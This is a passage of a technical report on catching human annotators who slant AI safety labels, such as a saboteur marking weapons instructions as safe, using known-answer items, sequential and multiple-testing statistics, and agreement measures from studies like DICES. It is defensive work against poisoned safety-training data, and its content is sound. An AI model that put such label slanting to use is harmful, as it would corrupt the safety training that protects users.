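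The companion paper also considers pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. The shortfall then shrinks at a rate of 1/n, and no other contract improves on that rate. Ipeirotis had already criticised pass marks in 2011, because good workers have no reason to do more than pass, while decent workers just below the mark lose their jobs. He suggested paying those decent workers a lower price, based on how many of them the buyer would need to reach the required quality. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue, however, that a pass mark gives the company firmer control over how much effort annotators choose to make.

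None of these contracts gives a biased annotator a reason to change. The model's lazy annotator labels at random, without favouring either answer, and the companion paper states that it does not assume bad intentions. An annotator who reads every item closely and then labels the weapons instructions safe is already making full effort.

The reaction to the bar does apply to bias. In the example contract, an ordinary annotator is 95% accurate. If the bonus threshold is 90%, this person can make another 250 errors in 5,000 labels before average accuracy falls to 90%, and the narrow bias requires only 40 errors.

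### Choosing items with certain answers

Liu and colleagues draw two criteria from their model. First, the correct answer to a test item should be certain. If people split evenly over two replies, neither choice can be used to tell whether the annotator was thinking or guessing. One of their examples of a bad test item is a pair of short histories of the bed, neither clearly better. Second, test items should have the same format as the ordinary work and come from the same mix. Otherwise annotators can recognise the test items and save their effort for them.

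The company uses a reward model to find known-answer items. A difference of d between the model's scores for two replies gives an estimated probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply. The item's certainty is twice the amount by which that probability exceeds one half. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a certainty of 0.46, while a difference of 5 gives 99.3% and 0.99. The company ranks its unlabelled pairs by certainty and takes the top few dozen, or up to a hundred. Human experts can then remove any that look doubtful.

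Liu and colleagues checked this method on six preference datasets with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. For most of the datasets, the model agreed with the dataset's preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. It agreed less often on the full datasets. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

That result is less reassuring for safety labels than it looks. PKU-SafeRLHF is the dataset closest to safety work, but the researchers left out every pair in which both replies were safe or both were unsafe, where a safety policy gives the least help. The preferences in another dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4's ratings, so a match there shows only that two models agree. If no expert screened the answers, an accuracy just above 90% would still leave nearly one in ten in dispute, or up to about five in a set of 50.

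A reward model trained on labels from annotators who shared a bias may also reproduce their answers with high confidence. The buyer would then put the bias into the answer key, and honest annotators would fail.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online studies. Each person chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Seven pairs were ordinary items and two were test items. The researchers told participants that they would earn a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they correctly answered an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

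Half of the participants got ordinary-looking test items, the two pairs with the highest certainty. The other half got the same two pairs with an added sentence that told them which reply to select. Survey researchers call this an instructional manipulation check. Accuracy on the seven ordinary items came out as follows:

| Type of test item | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
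| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Annotators who passed the known-answer items did better work in both halves of the experiment than those who failed, and the gap was wider when the items looked ordinary. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking items are better for identifying good annotators.

The direction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only seven ordinary items, one mistake lowers a participant's score by 14 percentage points. Even if half of each group had passed, which is close to the best case for precision, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two gaps by about five points, which is more than the observed difference of 4.1. There were also only two test items, so someone who chose at random would pass both a quarter of the time.

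The instructed items had a further problem. In one, a user wanted to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. In the version Liu and colleagues published, the added sentence told participants to select the reply that recommended hurtful posts, although the general instructions asked for the safer reply. A participant who judged the replies carefully but skimmed the end of the prompt would have failed the item.

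The study also didn't measure whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because both halves had the same bonus. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested bonuses on a different task, in which workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. Bonuses paid after the task did not improve quality, and neither did higher pay for photographs with more faces.

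The choice of ordinary items matters most to a buyer worried about bias, because the researchers kept only those for which a second reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore found that people who fail easy safety questions also do worse on other fairly easy ones. It didn't include anyone known to be biased or measure accuracy on borderline items.

### Attention checks

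An attention check tests whether someone is reading. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows researchers to use two kinds, instructional manipulation checks and nonsensical questions. It distinguishes both from comprehension checks, which test whether participants have understood the task. An annotator with a narrow bias could pass all of these checks.

Known-answer items are imperfect even as tests of attention. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* explains that people often skip text that seems unnecessary for answering the question, especially when the check looks like the questions around it. YouGov, the polling company, found that people were about 7 percentage points more likely to pass when no line break separated the instructions from the rest of the question. A buyer who dismissed everyone who failed would therefore be selecting annotators partly by how they read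 a screen.

Careless people can also pass attention checks. Kay (2025) gave participants on three platforms 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and Connect, people who agreed with one statement mostly tended to disagree with its opposite. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people tended to agree with both statements or reject both for more than 96% of the pairs. Removing participants who failed common attention checks did not solve the problem, and neither did recruiting only workers with good reputations.

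A buyer may still want a few attention checks, because they are cheap and can remove people who aren't reading at all. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the manual for an annotation tool, describes a setup that warns annotators after two failures and blocks them after five. The tool can also fail any answer that arrives too quickly for the annotator to have read the item. But these checks don't test whether annotators apply the labelling policy, so a buyer looking for bias needs real safety items with known answers.

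### Easy items and borderline bias

Most methods of making a reliable answer key favour easy items. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences, had three people label each example and kept only those on which all three agreed, deliberately excluding borderline cases. That makes sense for a benchmark, where a disputed answer would make a model's errors hard to interpret, but it removes the cases where a biased annotator has the most freedom to slant the label.

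Suppose half of the target class in the example contract is clear-cut and half is borderline. The biased annotator makes the usual 5% of errors on the clear-cut half but mislabels 85% of the borderline half as safe, which averages to the same 45 errors in 100 as before. If every known-answer item comes from the clear-cut half, this annotator has the same expected score as everyone else, and adding more such items won't reveal the bias.

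However, the certainty that Liu and colleagues ask for can come from a written policy, even where ordinary readers disagree. Under Surge's guidance, for example, a word or two decides the label for the office break-in question. Many annotators may get an item like that wrong, though it has a definite answer. Buyers could have an expert panel rule on such cases, record which sentence of the policy decides each one, and leave out any that the policy doesn't settle.

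Honest annotators will fail these harder items more often, so a fixed pass mark would be unfair. The buyer should instead compare each annotator with others who answered the same items. Someone who misses difficult items in every class probably needs training. The buyer should look more closely at anyone who does well on difficult fraud and self-harm items but keeps wrongly approving difficult weapons items.

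Dropping everyone who scores badly can also do harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators in an analysis of two preference datasets. The majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removed annotators' inconsistency evidently leaned in a particular direction and was not just random noise. The study filtered on inconsistency, not known answers, but a buyer who removes people for failing test items could shift the labels in a similar way. The buyer should check how the remaining labels change before discarding anyone's work.

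The companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues proposes monitoring annotators without known answers, by checking whether they are consistent with themselves. This suits preference labels because it doesn't require everyone to share one correct answer. But it offers little protection against bias, because someone who always passes a certain kind of weapons question will be consistent.

### Where the answers come from

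Experts are the obvious source of answers, but they are expensive. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) cites their pay as one reason to look for ways to assess workers without known answers. One way to limit the cost is to use experts only after the annotators have finished. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method that chooses which answers an expert should check next, based on how much each check would improve the results and help expose faulty workers.

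Programmatic gold is a cheaper way to make many items. It alters data that people have already labelled to produce new items with known answers. People choose which alterations to use and audit the process. For safety labels, a buyer might take a question that the policy allows and reword it so that the policy requires a refusal. This could produce closely matched pairs near the border of a rule, the kind of items that selection by confidence tends to leave out. If an alteration doesn't have the intended effect and the reworded question is still acceptable, every item made in the same way may have the wrong answer.

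Potato can also turn ordinary items into known-answer items when at least three annotators have answered them and all agree. It doesn't count machine raters as annotators here, because tools that share a reference database make the same mistakes, which could then enter the answer key. Human annotators can also share mistakes. If three of them had the narrow bias and passed the same replies, 45% of the target class could enter the key as safe.

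The people who check an answer key also need to be checked. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of label errors in existing datasets, used crowd workers who had approval rates of at least 97% and were asked to explain each label. Even so, 49.2% of their work was rejected, often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied.

Errors in the key can make an honest annotator look like a biased one. Suppose a buyer has ten known-answer items in some class, all marked unsafe, but four of them are safe under the policy. An ordinary annotator will correctly label about 3.8 of those four safe, and will wrongly label about 0.3 of the other six safe. The buyer therefore measures an error rate of about 41%, close to the 45% that the biased annotator would produce in the target class.

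Looking at results item by item helps to find errors in the answer key. Potato's dashboard shows which known-answer items annotators miss most often. If all 200 annotators in the example contract were ordinary and saw the same item, about 10 would miss it if the key were right, and about 190 if it were wrong. The buyer should review an item with a high miss rate rather than delete it automatically. If a supplier has taught everyone the wrong rule, nearly all its annotators will miss items whose answers are correct, and deleting those items would destroy the best evidence of the problem.

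Luck also affects scores, because each annotator sees few test items in any one class. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* recommends confidence intervals to separate error-prone people from those who were unlucky on a few tasks. Before acting on a low score, a buyer should also let the annotator explain the disputed labels, since the explanation may reveal a mistake in the answer key.

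### Keeping the items useful

Annotators can sometimes recognise test items, and they can use software to answer them. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of the Prolific users in one study had used language models for some of their survey work. Prolific claims to detect about four in five AI-assisted responses.

The first remedy is for the buyer to retire old items and add new ones, because small pools lead to repetition and workers may share the answers. Rotation makes scores harder to compare, since annotators who join at different times face different tests. Potato addresses a version of this problem by reporting a separate score on a pool that is the same for everyone. A buyer could keep a small common set for comparison and rotate the rest, as long as it watches for signs that annotators have learned the common set.

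Test items should also match the real work in length, subject and layout, and arrive in the same way, so that annotators can't recognise them. The surest way to achieve this is to choose them from the real work after the annotators have delivered their labels. The buyer draws a random sample from each class and asks experts to label it without seeing the original answers. Nobody can recognise these items in advance, because the buyer hasn't yet chosen them. The drawback is that the expert labels arrive only after the annotators have finished the work.

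Telling annotators whether they got known-answer items right could help an honest annotator who has misread a safety policy, but it also reveals which items are tests and what the buyer is looking for. In the face-labelling study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, visible gold (known-answer items with feedback) was the only one of five standard methods that improved quality. Its best version raised the accuracy of the boxes by about 7.5% over the baseline. By default, Potato grades known-answer items without showing annotators the result. A buyer can use one pool of items to teach annotators and a second, undisclosed pool to detect biased labels.

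The buyer needs to keep the answer key for the undisclosed pool private. Potato stores the answers in a file that belongs to the labelling task, so a supplier that runs such a tool for the buyer may be able to read them. The supplier might also want its annotators to look good. The buyer can keep the answers from the supplier by sending the test items through the ordinary queue without them and grading the labels on its own systems. Within the buyer's company, only the people who write and grade the items need access to the key, and a record of who has opened it will help the buyer check for a leak if scores suddenly improve.

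## How many known-answer items it takes to catch a narrow bias

A buyer with a reliable, private answer key still has to decide how many known-answer items each annotator should label. In the example contract, that number can range from six to 4,800, depending on what the buyer tests.

### Testing overall accuracy

Suppose the buyer mixes in items of every kind and counts only the total number of errors. An ordinary annotator gets 5% wrong and the biased one gets 5.8% wrong. The buyer wants a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for the sample size:

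n ≥ ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the error rates of the ordinary and the biased annotator. The values of z come from the normal distribution: z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The contract's numbers give

n ≥ ((1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.234) ÷ 0.008)² ≈ 4,800

An optional correction, used because errors come in whole numbers, adds 1 ÷ 0.008, or 125, items. The buyer would therefore need correct answers to almost all of the 5,000 items the annotator labels, and would still wrongly flag about ten of the 199 ordinary annotators.

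### Testing the right class

The same bias is easy to catch if the buyer already suspects the target class, because the comparison there is between 5% and 45%. The buyer could give each annotator six known-answer items from that class and flag anyone who gets at least two wrong. For an annotator with error rate p, the probability of a flag is

1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no errors and of exactly one error. With p = 0.05, the result is 1 − 0.735 − 0.232, or 3.3%. With p = 0.45, it is 1 − 0.028 − 0.136, or 84%. No smaller test reaches 80% power while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

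Those six items have to come from the target class. If the buyer picks known-answer items at random from the whole contract, only one in 50 belongs to that class, so getting six takes 300 items on average. A random set of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none. Even a random set of 300 includes fewer than six 44% of the time, which lowers the power of the two-error rule from 84% to 75%. The buyer can avoid that loss with the same 300 items by choosing exactly six from each class.

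### Testing every class

A buyer who doesn't know the target class has to test every annotator on all 50 classes. With 200 annotators, that makes 10,000 tests, and in all but one of them the annotator is labelling normally. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, about 330 tests would produce false flags. An ordinary annotator would pass all 50 tests only 19% of the time, so about 160 of the 199 ordinary annotators would be flagged in at least one class.

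The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate the buyer will accept across all tests by the number of tests. With an accepted rate of 0.05 and 10,000 tests, each test can have a false-alarm rate of 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false flag in the workforce below 5%.

To find a test that strict, we need the probability of making exactly k errors on n items, which is

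C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up from the flagging threshold to n gives the probability of a flag. The smallest test that meets the limit and keeps 80% power uses 21 items per class and flags an annotator at eight errors. An ordinary annotator makes eight or more errors with a probability of 0.0000044, and the biased one does so 80% of the time.

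The sample-size formula would have given only 12 items, because it uses the normal distribution, which approximates such rare events poorly. With 12 items, the buyer would have to set the threshold at seven errors to meet the limit, and would catch the biased annotator only 26% of the time.

Testing an annotator with 21 items in each of 50 classes takes 1,050 items, about a fifth of everything that person labels. If all 200 annotators get the same test items, experts need to answer only 1,050 items, but the buyer pays for 210,000 labels it doesn't need. If experts instead check a separate sample of each annotator's finished work, no labels are wasted, but the experts may have to make 210,000 judgements.

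Published recommendations are much lower. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Prolific experiment, warn that too few golden questions leave the system open to attack, but their upper figure of a hundred is less than a tenth of 1,050. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, an earlier paper by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, analyzes how to divide a worker's time between known-answer items and real ones when the answers are numerical estimates, such as prices or football point spreads. If the buyer scores workers on the known-answer items alone, the best number is roughly the square root of all the items a worker answers, or about 70 for an annotator with 5,000. It is lower if the buyer also uses the other answers to score workers.

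Their rule minimises the average error of the final estimates, and a bias in one class out of 50 barely affects that average. If the buyer in the example contract chose each annotator's 70 items at random, 24% of annotators would get none from the target class.

Even ordinary carelessness can take many items to detect in preference labels. In their companion paper, Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the expert needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even optimistically assuming that the expert knows what share of people would prefer each reply. Most pairs in those datasets were close calls. The researchers add that a company able to pay for that much checking could have the experts do the labelling instead.

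### Cheaper designs

The buyer can reduce the number of items by testing fewer classes, stopping early when the evidence is clear, or retesting only annotators whose results look suspicious. The table compares these designs for the example contract.

| Design | Items per annotator | Chance of catching the biased annotator | Expected false flags in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six items in every class, flag at two errors | 300 | 84% | 328 |
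| 21 items in every class, flag at eight | 1,050 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 19 items in each of the five most harmful classes, flag at seven | 95 | 83% if the target class is one of the five | 0.02 |
| Sequential test in every class | about 200 | about 80% | 0.03 |
| Six items in every class, then 30 fresh items after a flag | about 350 | 83% | 0.03 |

Concentrating on the most harmful classes saves the most items. A missed bias in weapons instructions could matter far more than one in mild insults, so the buyer might test only five classes. This cuts the number of tests to 1,000 and relaxes the Bonferroni limit tenfold, which lowers the requirement only from 21 items per class to 19. Almost all of the saving comes from skipping the other 45 classes, where a biased annotator would go undetected. The buyer could give those classes a lighter test instead.

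Sequential testing still covers every class but stops each test once the answers are clear enough. The standard method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The buyer keeps a running score equal to the probability of the answers so far if the annotator is biased, divided by their probability if the annotator is ordinary. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 9 (0.45 ÷ 0.05), and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.58 (0.55 ÷ 0.95).

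Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* gives approximate stopping points that depend on the false-alarm rate α and the chance β of missing a biased annotator. The buyer clears the annotator when the score falls to β ÷ (1 − α) and flags them when it reaches (1 − β) ÷ α. With α at 0.000005 and β at 0.2, the stopping points are 0.2 and 160,000.

Three correct answers in a row bring the score down to 0.19, so 86% of ordinary annotators clear a class after three items. An ordinary annotator needs about four items per class on average, or 200 over all 50 classes. The biased annotator needs an average of 14 or 15 in the target class, but the buyer pays for that many only where errors keep appearing.

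However, the test clears people on very little evidence. Someone who mislabels 20% of a class, rather than 45%, has a 51% chance of answering the first three items correctly. An annotator who behaves well only at the start of a contract would also pass. The buyer can restart the tests from time to time, but each round reduces the saving and raises the chance of a false alarm.

*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) adapts the same test to the items themselves. It treats each worker as an experiment the buyer can run to find an item's true label, and gives a way to decide which worker to consult next and when to stop. This saves labels on easy items, but it uses the workers' error rates to infer the true label and doesn't test whether any worker is biased.

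### A second test before any sanction

Factories have long used a two-step version of the same idea, called double sampling. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes an inspector who accepts a batch with few defects, rejects one with many, and draws a second sample only if the first sample's defect count falls in between. A buyer of safety labels can change this so that a bad first result leads only to a second test, not a penalty.

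In the example contract, everyone first labels six items per class. The buyer flags anyone who gets at least two wrong in a class, gives them 30 fresh items from that class, and confirms the flag if they make eight or more errors. On the second test, an ordinary annotator makes 1.5 errors on average and has a probability of about 0.00008 of making eight or more. The biased annotator makes 13.5 on average and reaches eight 99% of the time. This annotator has a 0.84 chance of being flagged by the first test, so the overall chance of catching them is 0.84 × 0.99, or 83%.

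The first test produces about 330 flags, so the second requires about 9,900 answers, or roughly 49 per annotator on average. The whole procedure uses a third as many test labels as the design with 21 items per class, and it has slightly more power. But it needs a larger answer key. If annotators share their test items, experts have to answer 36 items per class instead of 21.

The second set must use new items because the buyer selected these annotators for their bad results. Anyone flagged in the first test has an error rate of at least 33% on those six items, even if their real rate is 5%. Combining the old answers with the new ones would therefore bias the second test against annotators who were flagged by chance. Reusing items would also repeat any errors in the answer key, which would appear to confirm the first result.

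On these numbers, only about one in 390 first flags would be correct, so a first flag is very weak evidence against a person. If the contract contains one biased annotator, about 97% of confirmed flags would be correct. If it contains none, any confirmed flag would be false, but the chance of getting at least one is only about 3%.

In the meantime, the buyer can still set aside the whole class of 100 labels after each first flag. This would hold back about 33,000 of the contract's million labels, a small loss for protecting the model, and no annotator would lose pay or an account over a result that is probably bad luck.

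### Pooling people and controlling false discoveries

Pooling results across annotators works well when they share a bias. Suppose the supplier trained its annotators in ten cohorts of 20, and everyone in one cohort learned the same wrong rule. If each annotator labels one test item per class, the buyer has 20 answers for every combination of cohort and class. There are 500 combinations, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.0001. Flagging a combination at seven errors meets that limit and catches the biased cohort 87% of the time, with only 50 test items per annotator. The 20 members should each get a different item, because one badly chosen item could make them all fail. If only one member is biased, the cohort's expected errors in the affected class rise from 1 to 1.4, which is too small a change to notice.

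Merging classes increases the number of known-answer items needed. If the buyer combined the 50 classes into ten groups of five, the biased annotator's error rate in the affected group would be only 13%. By the sample-size formula, the buyer would then need more than 200 items per group, or more than 2,000 in all.

The buyer could instead accept some false flags, as long as they make up a small share of all flags. The expected share is called the false discovery rate, and the standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The buyer first calculates a p-value for each test, which is the chance that an ordinary annotator would do at least as badly. To keep this rate to 10%, the buyer sorts the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 10% × 1/10,000, the next with 10% × 2/10,000, and so on. The buyer then flags the test with the last p-value that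 is within its limit, along with every test before it in the list.

This hardly helps when only one annotator is biased, because the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00001, which still takes 21 items per class. The limit is looser when more combinations of annotator and class are biased. If 200 of the 10,000 combinations were biased, 11 items per class would be enough, with a flag at four errors. The buyer would expect to find 162 of the 200, along with 15 false flags, so about 9% of the flags would be wrong.

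Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, used this kind of control to find position bias, the habit of choosing the left or right option regardless of content. Their method doesn't need known answers. It estimates a common ranking of the items from everyone's comparisons, along with each annotator's bias toward one side. It also gives every annotator a decoy variable that resembles their real one but has no effect on the answers. The number of decoys that look biased indicates how many of the flagged annotators were probably flagged wrongly.

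The researchers simulated 150 annotators, 50 of them biased, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The method found between 48 and 50 of the biased annotators on average, and the actual false discovery rate was between 10% and 13%. In real data, nobody knew which annotators were biased, so the researchers inspected the flagged ones by hand. In a set of image-quality comparisons, many of the flagged annotators had chosen the left image every time, which the researchers traced to a button that the website selected by default.

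Xu and colleagues also show why counting left and right clicks isn't enough. In a reading-difficulty task, two people each chose the left text in all six of their comparisons. One agreed with the overall ranking on five comparisons and the other on three, and the method flagged only the second person.

These results are encouraging, but bias was much easier to detect in the simulation than it would be in the example contract. A third of the simulated annotators were biased, and the bias could appear anywhere in their work. The method estimates one leaning per annotator, so a buyer looking for narrow bias would have to extend it to estimate a separate leaning for each annotator in each class.

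### Weaker biases and badly drawn classes

All these designs assume that the biased annotator mislabels 45% of a class whose boundaries the buyer has drawn correctly. Power falls quickly when either assumption fails. Suppose the buyer's class covers weapons in general, but the annotator wrongly passes 45% of instructions for printed guns, which make up half the class, and mislabels only 5% of the rest. The error rate across the class is then 25%. The table gives the chance of catching the annotator at several error rates.

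| Error rate in the tested class | How it could arise | Six items, flag at two | 21 items, flag at eight | Six items, then 30 fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Original bias, class drawn correctly | 84% | 80% | 83% |
| 30% | Weaker bias | 58% | 28% | 42% |
| 25% | Bias affects half of the class | 47% | 13% | 23% |
| 15% | Bias affects a quarter of the class | 22% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Adding known-answer items helps only up to a point, because each class contains just 100 items. Even with correct answers to all 100, the buyer can flag an annotator only at 18 or more errors under the Bonferroni limit. That threshold catches an annotator who mislabels 20% of the class 73% of the time, so a saboteur who labels one dangerous reply in five as safe would have a 27% chance of going undetected.

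The buyer can group the same test items in more than one way, for example by topic and again by how the user framed the request. This needs no new items if each new group contains at least 21. But adding 50 groups doubles the number of tests, which raises the threshold for 21 items from eight errors to nine. The buyer gains some chance of catching a bias that spans topics, but the chance of catching the original bias falls from 80% to 66%.

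Hard classes cause the opposite problem. If honest annotators mislabel 15% of the items in a class, each has a 0.8% chance of making at least eight errors out of 21. That is nearly 2,000 times the rate the buyer planned for, and would produce one or two false flags among the 200 annotators in that class alone. The buyer should therefore set each class's threshold from honest annotators' error rate in that class.

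### Task-dependent bias in Galaxy Zoo

The best published evidence on errors confined to certain kinds of item comes from astronomy. In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) studied how volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo 2 project classified images as showing a smooth galaxy, a disk or an artifact. On 23% of the images, the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the correct answer. The mistakes depended on features of the image, such as the size of the galaxy, so adding more volunteers would not have cancelled them out.

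Kamar and colleagues compared several models of these errors. One estimates a separate confusion matrix for each volunteer, while another uses a single matrix for everyone. Their most elaborate model predicts a shared matrix for each image from 52 measured features, then mixes it with the volunteer's own matrix. It relies more on the shared matrix for volunteers with few labels.

In a run with 1,000 images, the researchers gave the combined model correct answers to half of them and tested it on the rest. Majority voting was right 76% of the time and the combined model 94%. The model corrected three-quarters of the majority's mistakes and introduced only one new error. These gains depended on the known answers, because the models that used image features beat the others only when they had some correct answers to learn from. Extra votes helped those models but made Dawid and Skene's method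 less accurate.

No test of individual volunteers could have worked on that data. In samples of this size, about 5,800 volunteers gave an average of 3.5 labels each, so a typical person saw fewer than two images with known answers. The model succeeded because the volunteers shared a bias, so it could learn their common pattern of mistakes from about 10,000 labels, 20 on each of 500 known images.

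The results measure how accurately the model recovered the correct answers, not how often it would flag a biased person or wrongly flag an honest one. Kamar and colleagues also considered giving each volunteer a matrix that varies with the image, which is the feature that would matter most for a lone biased annotator. They judged it infeasible because, for 1,000 images and 5,800 volunteers, it would have meant estimating 5.8 million matrices from about 20,000 labels. In their combined model, each volunteer's own matrix is therefore the same for every image.

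That model would probably miss the biased annotator in the example contract. The shared matrix for the target class would show a miss rate of 5.2% instead of 5%, because the 40 extra errors are mixed in with 20,000 labels. The annotator's own matrix would average the bias over all 50 classes, as Dawid and Skene's does. But the contract supplies 100 labels per annotator in each class, so a buyer could estimate the separate matrices that the Galaxy Zoo data could not support.

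## Agreement and disagreement among the raters of the DICES conversations

Honest people often disagree about whether a reply is safe, but the tests so far assume that every item has one correct label and that honest annotators only occasionally miss it. A buyer who treats every disagreement as an error will flag many honest annotators. The disagreement can be large, as in DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations in which Oesterling and colleagues found raters misreading their instructions.

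### The conversations and the raters

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They picked 350, half of which already had an unsafe label. About 22% of the conversations were about race and 14% were about politics. Experts judged more than 40% of the conversations benign.

For DICES-350, the researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups formed from three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, so any two raters can be compared on the full set. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item, so two raters may have few items in common.

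For each conversation, the raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the overall rating was unsure. Under this rule, a low error rate on each question can produce a much higher error rate in the overall rating. If a rater has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and the errors are independent, the rater will call a safe conversation unsafe 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

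An in-house expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. A method that took the majority as the truth would therefore count raters as wrong for siding with the experts on those conversations. Agreement can't expose a leaning that most raters share, even with more than 100 raters per item. The experts may not always be right either, since Oesterling and colleagues found that some of their labels rested on one reading of an ambiguous policy.

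### Screening out unreliable raters

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was 120 seconds, and they counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who analysed these ratings together with those from a larger DICES set in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, list disagreeing with other raters "at an anomalously high rate" as another warning sign. Someone then inspected each suspected rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. That check helps, but the criterion is awkward for a dataset meant to preserve disagreement, because it puts raters with unusual but sincere views under suspicion. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere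 disagreement from error.

The published counts from before and after the screening show that the researchers removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine (Latino or Latina) raters. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large between men and women. The men may have rushed more often, but the counts don't show whether they did. A buyer who screens annotators can make the same comparison in a few minutes, and should look more closely if one group loses far more people than another.

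### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. With many raters, we can average it over all pairs. In one DICES conversation, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 remaining raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe, leaving 8 unsure. The 104 raters form 5,356 pairs. Of these, 1,830 agree on unsafe, 595 on safe and 28 on unsure, so raw agreement is 2,453 ÷ 5,356, or 46%.

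Raw agreement can look high merely because one label is common. Two people who call 90% of everything safe without reading it will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two people would match if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters label 100 conversations like this:

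| | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A says safe | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 75 of the 100 conversations. By chance, both would say unsafe 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% of the time and both would say safe 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5% of the time, so they would agree 56% of the time. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 0.43.

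Kappa compares two people. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, including raters who have each labelled only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from everyone's labels would differ. The table contains 65 unsafe labels and 135 safe ones, so this chance is 2 × 65 × 135 ÷ (200 × 199), or 44%. The observed disagreement is 25%, so alpha is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.44, which is again 0.43. Kappa and alpha differ when raters use the labels at very different rates, because kappa is calculated using each rater's own rate, while in alpha a difference in rates counts as disagreement.

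*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports low alpha values for the DICES raters, 0.19 among men and 0.16 among women. Given the overall mix of labels, an alpha of about 0.17 means that two raters gave the same overall label about 57% of the time, compared with about 48% expected by chance.

### The example contract and the prevalence effect

In the example contract, these measures give the following expected values:

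| Measure | Two ordinary annotators | Biased and ordinary annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, all classes | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Kappa, all classes | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Raw agreement, target class | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| Kappa, target class | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha, target class | 0 | −0.21 |
| AC1, target class | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Kappa over the whole contract reveals the bias no better than raw agreement does. It doesn't help inside the target class either, because there it is zero for every pair of annotators. All 100 items in that class are unsafe, and two ordinary annotators each label about 95 of them unsafe. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, which is exactly how often they do agree. The biased annotator labels 55% of the items unsafe, so chance agreement with an ordinary annotator is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 54.5%, which is also the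 actual figure.

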